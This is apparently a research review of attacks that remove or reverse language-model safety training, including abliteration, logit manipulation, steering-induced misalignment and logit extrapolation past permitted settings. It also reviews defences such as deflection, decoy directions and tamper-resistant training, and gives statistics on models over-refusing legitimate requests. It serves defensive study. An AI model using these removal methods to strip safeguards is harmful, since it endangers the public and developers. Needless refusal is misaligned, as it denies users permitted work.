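Beyond a certain point, the separation also weakens the vector's effect on the trait. For power-seeking in Qwen-14B, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 on a ten-point scale. A strict limit on changes to the trait preserved 1.52 of this increase and brought attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. A looser limit lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points and cut the increase in the trait score to 0.65.

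One learned direction does not work for every vector. The directions for the three traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. After the researchers removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector, the vector still raised Qwen-7B's attack success rate by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 for the original. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Getting the full benefit therefore requires repeating the optimisation for each vector.

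In Qwen-7B, both adding and subtracting the corrected vectors made most jailbreaks less successful than they were without steering. This is odd, because removing only the harmful part of a vector should return attack success to the unsteered rate. A simple push along one refusal direction wouldn't explain it either, since that would lower attack success with one sign and raise it with the other. The optimisation rewards any increase in refusal beyond the unsteered level, so besides separating out the harmful part, it probably finds vectors that disrupt jailbreaks in their own right.

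### Steering and broad misalignment

Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can do the same. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran it and the original model on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added the resulting vector to the original model's activations.

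As a control, they repeated the procedure with secure code. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B gave answers that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of harmful requests:

| Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original with insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
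| Original with secure-code vector | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rates. In five other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the insecure-code vector again produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning on insecure code did. Very strong steering made the text incoherent. At the highest strength tested on Qwen3.5-27B, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent, and none counted as harmful.

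The secure-code control shows that not every vector from fine-tuning on code has this effect. Nearly all the replies under that vector were coherent, so incoherent text does not explain the absence of harmful answers. But the researchers did not scale the secure-code vector to match the insecure-code one, so it may have had less effect because it was shorter. Fine-tuning on secure code raised harmful answers to between 10% and 15%, while the vector derived from it did not raise them at all, so averaged activation differences evidently capture only part of what fine-tuning changes.

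A larger problem is that both sets consist of openly harmful requests. A model that had only lost its refusals would also score high on them, so these results do not show that steering made the models misaligned in any broader sense. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct request for help with a crime, yet give a harmful answer to an ordinary question. An abliterated model can answer ordinary questions much as the original model would, even though it rarely refuses harmful ones.

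Ordinary questions are therefore the better test of misalignment. The post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that adding a vector optimised on a single example made a model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Loss of refusal is a poor explanation for that result, because a model has little reason to refuse such questions.

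## Defences and how well they hold

Li and Kasneci's corrected steering vectors help a developer who steers a model in good faith, but an attacker would use the uncorrected ones. An attacker can likewise leave out many defences against removal and reversal.

### Defences that need an operator

A company that serves a model through an API can filter requests and replies and monitor activations. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompt filters miss changes to the logits, which happen after the model has read the prompt. Reply filters can catch the result, but only while the model stays closed. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) concludes that a defence for open-weight models has to be inside the weights, since an attacker can discard everything else.

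A provider can also restrict the token probabilities that its API returns. Restrictions on GPT-3.5's API, including a cap of five log-probabilities per token, limited Liu, Han and colleagues to one-token answers. The same restrictions would hinder an attacker who relies on logit arithmetic until someone releases or steals the weights.

The other defences in this section change the weights before release.

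### Changing how a model declines

Refusals use a small, predictable vocabulary. An attacker who controls the logits can force a compliant opening and then lower the scores of typical refusal words at every step, which also blocks a refusal later in the reply. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to answer a related but harmless question when they can no longer refuse. In their training data, the response to a request for ideas on stealing from a museum describes how museums protect their collections.

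They combined 100 harmful requests with 34 compliant openings to make 3,400 training examples. Each example has a deflecting answer y₊ and a harmful answer y₋ to the same request p, and both answers start with the same opening. Training minimises

−log σ(β · [log π(y₊|p) − log π(y₋|p)]) − λ · log π(y₊|p)

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β and λ are fixed positive numbers (λ is not the alignment strength here). The first term rewards the model for preferring the deflecting answer. The log-probability of the shared opening cancels out in the brackets, so this term trains only what follows the opening. The second term makes the deflecting answer likely in absolute terms.

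The second term seems to matter a great deal. Standard direct preference optimisation, which lacks it, can teach a model to prefer one answer to another without making the preferred answer likely. With that method, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 8.5% for the researchers' version.

They tested the defence on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with a Gemini model as judge:

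| Attack success with manipulated logits | Original model | After deflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 13.1% |

Qi and colleagues' method, which trains a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, reduced the rate for Llama-2 only to 59.4%. This attack suppresses that refusal. Deflection did little harm to general ability. Scores on a 100-question version of MMLU fell by one or two points, and scores on a similar version of TruthfulQA rose by two to six. Llama-3.2's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, but none of its replies to them counted as harmful.

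Rachidy and colleagues tested deflection against only one attack, whose forced opening closely resembles those in the training data. Deflection might also help against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which mainly changes the opening. It is less promising against an attacker who gives the deflecting model a negative weight, because the mixture then moves away from whatever that model was trained to produce, including its deflections.

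Training a model to give longer refusals is a defence against directional ablation. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusals are easy to erase because they are short and formulaic, which concentrates the signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each answered with a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and an ethical reason for refusing. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful.

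| Refusal rate, before → after removal | Ordinary model | Trained on extended refusals | Change in MMLU from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | −1.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | −1.3 points |

Removal also did more damage to the protected models than to unprotected ones, and left them less compliant. Llama-2 lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and about a tenth of its replies became incoherent.

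The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that kept the harmless overview but lost the refusal would still count as a refusal. This makes little difference to safety, but the table may overstate how often the refusal mechanism itself survived.

The reason for the protection is uncertain. Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute it to the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which shrank less in the protected models after removal. In Llama-2, however, the protected model still refused with a final distance of 61, while the ordinary model had stopped refusing most requests with a final distance of 83, so distance alone can't explain the protection.

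The researchers removed only one direction at a time from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Wollschläger and colleagues found concept cones, which suggest that an attacker could try removing several directions at once.

### Misleading the attacker

To remove a refusal direction, an attacker first has to find it, usually by subtracting average activations. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, corrupt that calculation. They rewrite a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large, irrelevant signal at right angles to the refusal direction. If a is the refusal component that such a neuron reads, it adds

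s · β · a² · σ(βa) · u

to the residual stream, where u is the decoy direction and s and β are fixed positive numbers. Because the decoy grows at least with the square of a, it is much larger for harmful requests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average refusal component was 11 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, so the decoy would be at least 121 times as large for the harmful ones.

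If the true difference between the averages has length 10 and the decoy adds 40 at right angles to it, the attacker's estimate has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the refusal direction. Erasing the estimated direction then removes mainly the decoy.

Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one GPU and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. After optimisation, standard removal succeeded less than 10% of the time in six model families. For Llama-3-8B, its success rate fell from 85% to 1.8%. An automated tool that searches for effective weight edits succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88.7% without the defence.

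The protection was much weaker against an attacker who erased the first direction, computed a new one from the altered activations, erased that too, and kept repeating the process. This raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B to 65%. The best of the more compute-intensive trained defences in the same comparison allowed 58%, so decoys are not the only defence with this weakness. A low success rate against one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

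Russinovich, of Microsoft, assumes attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. Training simulates the removal and teaches the altered model to give fluent answers with one critical element wrong. Separate training objectives keep the unaltered model close to its original behaviour.

A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that training can tie a behaviour to the attacked state. Russinovich taught the model to produce a marker phrase in response to certain prompts, either with removal simulated during training or without it:

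| Share of replies with the marker | Released model | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simulated removal | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Trained normally | 78.31% | 0.14% |

In the main experiment, seven of eight models met the criteria Russinovich had set in advance. After an attack removed their safety alignment, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence. Nothing in the answers marks which ones are wrong, so an attacker would have to check every critical detail.

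Repeated sampling recovers some of the correct information. Russinovich drew 64 answers from the protected Qwen3-14B, took the most common value for each element, and reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests. The figure was considerably higher for some other models. With a hypothetical checker that could confirm whether a value was right, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. A wrong procedure may itself be dangerous, and Russinovich says safe deployment would require closer control over the false content.

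Both defences assume that the attacker does not have the unprotected model. They could protect a new release, but if a model is already public, an attacker can use the original version. Neither is claimed to stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model on correct harmful answers.

### Training against tampering

Other developers have tried to make safety training survive fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training. If θ stands for the model's parameters, TAR minimises

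average of L(attack(θ))

where L measures how strongly the model favours harmful answers after each simulated attack. A second method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning self-defeating. It trains the parameters so that a step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes ordinary answers worse.

Both methods prepare a model for an attacker who trains it further. Directional ablation involves no training, so it can avoid these obstacles. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B:

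| Model | Removal success, BeaverTails | Removal success, AdvBench | Removal success, HarmBench | MMLU before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 97% | 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 73% | 96% | 93% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 26% | 62% | 33% | 47.4% |

SEAM hardly hindered the removal of safety alignment. TAR apparently did, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 20 points, which would make the model unattractive for most uses. The paper's figures for TAR are also inconsistent, so its resistance to removal is doubtful. A later comparison of several defences gives an 83% success rate for removal against TAR on BeaverTails, and an analysis of smaller attack budgets gives 77% on HarmBench for the full search.

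Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked, so the success rates apply to a persistent attacker. When they used a single variant, chosen in advance on separate requests, removal succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

Kuo and colleagues then adapted the approach to removal. Their abliteration-resistant tuning simulates removal at each training step, picks the edit that does most to encourage harmful answers, and adjusts the parameters to make those answers less likely after the edit. This is a form of gradient ascent, which Zhao and colleagues had applied to the unedited model. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B then had these success rates on BeaverTails:

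| Defence | Fine-tuning | Refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| Both | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method mainly helped against the attack it simulated, though TAR also reduced removal somewhat. Combining them kept most of the benefit of each, but removal still worked on two thirds of the requests. In a smaller Gemma model, the new training cut removal success from 93% to 49% but raised mistaken refusals of harmless instructions from zero to 11%.

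### Building safety in before fine-tuning

Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the text a model first learns from. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) examined six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different treatment of this text. One version used the raw data, and another used only passages that a classifier had rated as safe. The other four added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, and some also added labels marking harmful content, example refusals, or both.

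Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after removal. The version with every ingredient lost the fewest refusals. Adding either labels or example refusals to the rewritten passages also reduced the loss. The version with rewritten passages but neither addition refused the most requests before removal, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Refusals also fell in the raw-data and safe-only versions. The researchers conclude that combining several safety signals spreads them through the model and makes them harder to erase. Abu Shairah and colleagues make a similar argument about longer refusals.

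The attack used in this test may have been too weak. Agnihotri and colleagues describe centring the activations for harmful and harmless requests on each group's own average before finding the main direction of variation. This discards the difference between the averages, which normally gives the refusal direction. Their edit also left Qwen3's refusals intact, although Russinovich removed refusals from Qwen3-14B. With only 50 harmful requests, a measured refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The ranking of the ingredients is therefore tentative, and it comes from a single small model.

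Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than to teach it to refuse. Kuo and colleagues argue that defences which suppress harmful answers remain vulnerable as long as the model still has the knowledge behind them. Arithmetic on logits and activations can change which abilities a model uses, but it can't supply a procedure that none of the models involved has learned. If filtering works, its protection doesn't depend on which refusal direction an attacker finds or how many they erase.

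The benefit of filtering should be measured by whether the model's answers are specific and correct, which Souly and colleagues' measure partly does. Refusal rates are the wrong measure because a well-filtered model might stop refusing altogether after removal and still give an attacker nothing useful. Agnihotri and colleagues recorded only whether each model refused, so the loss of refusals in their safe-only version does not show that filtering failed.

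Russinovich notes that filtering cannot protect models that developers have already trained. Unlearning, the obvious alternative for those models, tries to erase knowledge after training, but Russinovich avoided it because attackers can often recover what it appears to remove. An attacker may also get around filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on it, or mixing in the outputs of a model that has it. Filtering therefore offers the most protection against people who have no other source of the information. It probably also makes models less useful in biology, chemistry and computer security, where harmless and dangerous uses draw on much of the same knowledge.

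### Training a model to notice steering

A model that could detect changes to its activations might be able to resist them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept it represented. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. It gave no false alarms when nothing had been added.

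Training Qwen2.5-32B to detect steering did not make it resist steering. Without any steering, the original model complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the trained model complied with 23%. With a vector added to encourage compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested.

Steering towards wrong answers to factual questions also worked better on the trained versions of all five models tested. In Gemma 2 9B, success rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of this increase reflects better fluency, since strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed coherent and gave the wrong answer.

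Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest two causes. The part of the computation that produces the model's report of the vector does not feed back into the answer to cancel the vector's effect, and even light fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. The second would explain the 23%, which appeared without steering. A developer who fine-tunes a model for any defensive purpose therefore needs to remeasure its ordinary refusals afterwards.

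The training also made Gemma less capable. Its score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on grade-school mathematics. Applying the learned change at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised these scores only to 58.0% and 33.2%.

Detection also depended on the vector's direction. It worked for vectors close to those used in training and almost never for others. Even a perfect detector would be of little use in an open-weight model, because its reports would go to whoever runs the model, who may be the attacker.

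### Newer models compared with their predecessors

If developers have adopted effective defences, refusals should be harder to remove from newer models. In November 2026, Young compared five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release. Every removal method had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much it could change the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Young then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to count how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused.

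The table gives the refusal rate of the newer model minus that of the older one, in percentage points. The figures after removal are averages over several direction-based methods. The adjusted figures subtract the difference between the unedited models.

| Older → newer model | Before removal | After removal | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | −2.4 |
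| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +0.9 |

The two measures differ most for Mistral. Before removal, the older model refused 55.7% of the requests and the newer one 73.6%. Afterwards they refused about 14.5% and 13.2%. An attacker ends up with about the same result from either model, so the unadjusted difference is close to zero. But the newer model started with more refusals and lost far more of them, so the adjusted difference is strongly negative. Similarly, the newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen still refused more after removal mainly because it had refused more to begin with. The unadjusted difference is more useful for judging how much protection remains, and the adjusted difference is more useful for judging whether the newer model's refusals are harder to remove.

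Only the increase in OLMo is clearly larger than chance variation. Young ran each removal method once on each of the larger models. When he repeated the runs on the smallest pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. If the larger models vary by a similar amount, the 95% interval for OLMo runs from 22 to 52 points, while the intervals for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral include zero. The interval for the smallest pair excludes zero under one assumption about this variation, but not under another that the data support about equally well.

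The choice of test requests also matters. Gemma's increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on those requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public test sets. One removal method also failed completely on the newer Gemma, and excluding that method lowers the overall difference from 4.7 to −1.1 points.

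The evidence for OLMo's increase is stronger. The increase appeared on both the public and the malicious-code requests, and it was 32.3 points when measured with a second judge. That check was useful because WildGuard and OLMo have the same developer, and OLMo's training data include prompts released with WildGuard. The normalisation of layer outputs, which makes direction-based edits incomplete in both OLMo models, does not explain the increase. When Young corrected one method for it, the newer model still refused 57.0 points more, down from 61.4 before the correction.

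Young did not test why the newer OLMo held up, but he mentions one possible explanation. In an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, training on more varied refusal openings made erasing a single direction less effective. Extended refusals may work similarly.

This resistance applied only to direction-based methods. Under a method that does not depend on finding a refusal direction, the newer OLMo refused 10.8% of the requests, compared with 13.3% for the older one. Under the same method, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 26.0 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, while the newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen's was 34.4 points higher. Each of these results comes from a single run.

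Young's limits on attempts and on changes to the model also make removal look harder than it is in practice. An edited version of the newer OLMo published by someone else refused only 0.7% of the requests. A similarly published edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's most effective edit of that model. Both published edits had average scores on five tests of ability within one point of the original models' averages.

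## What an adjustable harmlessness weight can offer, and to whom

Many people who want a model to refuse less have ordinary reasons, as the Swiss court staff did, and don't need refusals removed altogether. An adjustable harmlessness weight would let them choose how to weigh caution against usefulness. But the same weight scales the safety training that attackers try to reverse, so the risk depends largely on who can change it and how far.

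### Reasons to want a different setting

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from student teams defending computer networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and generic answers as refusals. The rate was highest for requests to strengthen systems against attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%).

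Explaining the purpose did not help. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that included a claim of authorisation, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Removing these claims lowered the refusal rate for the same tasks to 13.7%. A model can't check such a claim, which attackers also make, but a company that knows its customers can. A setting outside the conversation would let the company act on what it knows.

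Refusing harmless requests does not necessarily make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
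|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures. Much over-refusal therefore comes from imprecise training, which a developer can improve without giving anyone an adjustable harmlessness weight. *PolicyAlign* (2026), for example, trains models on a written safety policy. It made three models safer and, compared with other training methods, caused fewer refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

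Other studies report conflicting results on whether safety and over-refusal are correlated. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 across 32 leading systems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant relationship across 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. But among the safest families in that test, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions. A single developer may therefore face a trade-off that isn't visible in comparisons across developers.

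Disagreements about what a model should do are a better argument for an adjustable setting than over-refusal is, because better training can't settle them. A game studio may want violent dialogue, and someone who runs harassment training may need realistic examples of discriminatory language. A publisher in a country that prohibits alcohol may want a model that is stricter than usual.

A control is also useful only where two objectives compete. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models for helpfulness and correctness together. Both improved at every weight they tried, so users would have gained nothing from choosing between them.

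### Written rules and a provider's review

A single number can't express a rule such as "allow violence but not hatred". In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), a customer instead writes a description of the content it wants to allow and forbid, and the provider adds this safety configuration to the system prompt. In one example, a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

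Zhang and colleagues expect the provider to accept configurations only from authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, and to review and correct each one. The provider then gives the customer an interface with the approved configuration built in. End users have no direct access to the controllable model, because anyone who could write its configuration could ask it to allow anything. The arrangement therefore mainly serves organisations, and an individual who disagrees with the provider's defaults gains little from it.

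To train the model, the researchers sorted requests into eight categories of risk and wrote configurations that allowed different combinations of these categories. The same request appeared under some configurations that allowed it and others that forbade it. They penalized candidate answers slightly for each allowed risk they contained, more for failing to answer, and most for each forbidden risk. They trained the model first to imitate the better answers and then to produce them rather than worse ones.

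The scoring rule combines helpfulness with obedience to the configuration:

score = average of h · s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and s is 1 if the answer follows the configuration and −1 if it does not. Suppose a model answers an allowed request well (h = 0.8), refuses a forbidden one (h = 0) and answers another forbidden one fairly well (h = 0.6). Its score is (0.8 + 0 − 0.6) / 3, or about 0.07. A model that refused all three would score 0.

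The main automatic test had 3,200 prompts. These are the results for configurations of the kinds used in training:

| Model, given the written rules | Score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | −0.094 | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on configurations | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
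| GPT-4o, ordinary | 0.264 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, safety removed | 0.226 | 51.9% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o, first training stage only | 0.361 | 55.7% | 13.3% |

The models without safety training scored below the ordinary ones because they often ignored the rules they were given. Removing refusals is therefore a poor substitute for making them adjustable.

The GPT-4o results also show a weakness of the score. Training raised it by more than a third, while helpful answers that broke the rules became about 16 times as common. One good answer cancels one violation in the score, however serious the violation, so a provider would have to look at the two rates separately.

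The researchers also built CoSApien, a benchmark of 200 prompts that specialists wrote for five realistic configurations. A human annotator judged 77% of the trained Llama model's answers helpful and within the rules, and 8% helpful but against the rules. For a Llama model fine-tuned only on example answers and given five examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. Both models did worst on requests that were partly allowed and partly forbidden, but the benchmark has only 21 of these.

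### How well intermediate settings work

Numerical weights are less expressive than written rules but easier to vary. In the MAESTRO method, the user states the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single Llama-2-7B model to follow such statements. The reward for each training answer was the weighted sum of its scores on the stated objectives. The training procedure also learned which weights the model performed worst on and used those more often.

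The researchers tested 11 harmlessness weights from 0 to 1. On one dataset, their method's lowest weighted reward across these weights was 0.76. For the best of the other methods compared, which merges separately trained models, it was 0.41. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each weight.

When asked, for example, which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed game animals at a harmlessness weight of 0. At 0.5 it gave a similar list and added advice about laws and licences. At 1 it refused to answer. The refusal is a mistake because the question is ordinary, but the reward at that setting did not count usefulness.

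Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) builds the weights in during training and produces a separate model for each combination. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the harmlessness weight. The exact solution of alignment training, applied to a weighted sum of two rewards, gives

β · log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] = w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_harmless + constant

where π_start is the model before this training, and the constant is the same for all answers to a prompt. Rearranging gives

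r_help = {β · log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] − (1 − w) · r_harmless} / w + constant

A separate reward model supplies r_harmless. MODPO adjusts π until the right-hand side ranks the answers in each pair by helpfulness as the annotators did. The resulting π balances helpfulness and harmlessness in the chosen proportion.

Tsoi and Dönmez asked how many models a developer needs to cover the range between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Alpaca-7B models at six weights and tried to reach weights in between, either by using the nearest trained model or by averaging the parameters of its two neighbours. The table shows the average distance from a model trained directly at the desired weight, on the scales of the two models that scored the answers:

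| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbouring models | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging came closest overall but did poorly on helpfulness when helpfulness had a weight of 0.9. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. They conclude that developers should train a model for a specific setting when its exact behaviour matters.

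A control can also have little effect. *Swiss-Knife* generates several possible continuations at each step and uses separate components for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. Changing the weights barely altered the results. The correlation between the weight set for a quality and how much the answers showed that quality was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. The safety score was 0.973 when harmlessness had all the weight and between 0.955 and 0.965 when it had none.

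Equal weights gave the components equal influence only if the software first put their scores on a common scale. Harmlessness scores varied most between candidates, so without rescaling, weights of one third each would have given harmlessness about 52% of the influence and honesty about 9%. Users can therefore interpret a harmlessness weight only if someone has measured what the model does at each setting.

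### What a range limit restricts

A provider might allow only harmlessness weights between 0 and 1. It can enforce that limit if the model runs on its own machines, but users who have the model's parameters run the software themselves and can enter any number, including a negative one. In DeRa-style mixtures, a negative weight produces emulated disalignment.

The limit also depends on what the service returns. In DeRa's formula the logits change in a straight line as the alignment strength λ changes, and two points determine a line. A customer who received complete logits at two permitted settings, a and b, could calculate them for any other:

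z_λ = z_a + (λ − a) / (b − a) · (z_b − z_a)

With permitted settings of 0.5 and 1, this gives z₋₁ = 4 · z₀.₅ − 3 · z₁. In the earlier three-token example, "rude" had a probability of 0.07 at the first setting and 0.02 at the second. Applying the formula raises it to 0.71, the probability it had at λ = −1. This result is derived from the formula, and no study appears to have tried the method on a real service. Providers could largely prevent it by returning only a few token probabilities, or none.

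Even the permitted end of the range can be unsafe. In DeRa, a weight of 0 restores the base model, which followed malicious instructions far more often than the aligned model in Zhou and colleagues' Llama-2 tests. In MAESTRO, a harmlessness weight of 0 is meant to produce the behaviour of a model trained for helpfulness alone, which may answer harmful requests more readily than a base model would.

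*Swiss-Knife* stayed safe with the harmlessness weight at 0, probably because an aligned model drafts its candidates. The harmlessness component only chooses among drafts that are mostly safe already. How safe a system remains at the lowest setting depends on how much of its safety comes from outside the adjustable part.

A provider could set the minimum weight above 0, but the number alone is a poor guide to how often the model will refuse. If refusals disappear as abruptly as long reasoning did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a minimum of 0.5 could be almost as permissive as 0. Raising the weight on another objective may also weaken refusal, as steering for other traits does. The provider would need to choose a minimum rate of correct refusals and find the settings that achieve it.

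A prompt can state any weight, although Lee and colleagues trained their model on weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The model also followed weights for a pair of objectives it had not been trained to balance, which suggests that it interprets the stated weights to some extent. Its response to a negative harmlessness weight is unknown. A provider using this method would have to state the weights itself and prevent users from overriding them later in the prompt.

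### Whether a separate component is easier to invert

When developers train harmlessness separately, an attacker who has the separate components might be able to reverse it without damaging helpfulness or anything else. If the developers instead combine helpfulness and harmlessness equally in one reward, an attacker who has only the resulting model can reverse the combination as a whole.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Whole combination reversed | Only harmlessness reversed |
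|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and accurate | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Short and abusive | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

Reversing all the components favours the abusive reply, which is of little practical use, while reversing only harmlessness favours the detailed one. If real components behave like this, separating harmlessness from the others would make reversal more dangerous.

No study appears to have tested this inference directly, but two earlier results fit it. When Shi and colleagues gave their safety model a negative weight and their general preference model a positive one, harmlessness fell while helpfulness stayed about the same or rose. Zhou and colleagues reversed ordinary aligned models and got many abusive replies to innocent questions. The experiments used different models, data and measures, however, so the contrast between their results may have other causes.

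Tsoi and Dönmez reversed an objective during training by changing the sign of the second reward in MODPO, which made it favour shorter answers instead of longer ones. They tried this only with length, and each direction required its own training run. They warn that "steerability cuts both ways", since a user can push the same weight towards less safe answers.

Blending the objectives may not offer much protection. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found only about 3% of a model's parameters were critical to safety. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in ordinary chat models whose developers had not provided a separate component. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026, not the similarly named study by Wollschläger and colleagues) gives an ordinary aligned model contrasting instructions and does arithmetic on the resulting logits to turn its safety up or down.

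A model can also contain a permissive setting without a separate component. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that switches between modes on instruction. Its average safety score was 0.967 in protective mode and 0.624 in permissive mode. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of about the same size, scored 0.708.

Separating the harmlessness component makes it easier to leave out, which is a simpler step than inverting it. If most of the system's safety is in that component, leaving it out removes most of the safety without any calculation. To test whether separation also makes inversion easier, researchers could train one blended model and one pair of separate components on the same data, reverse both, and compare how harmful and useful the answers are at equal distances from the base model.

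### Where to put the fixed limits

Google already offers adjustable safety on models it runs. Google's *Safety settings* page describes filters that customers can set for several kinds of content, and gives video game dialogue as a reason to loosen them. Customers can't turn off protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, these protections also cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google's *Safety and content filters*, for its business service, lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information among the things customers can't unblock.

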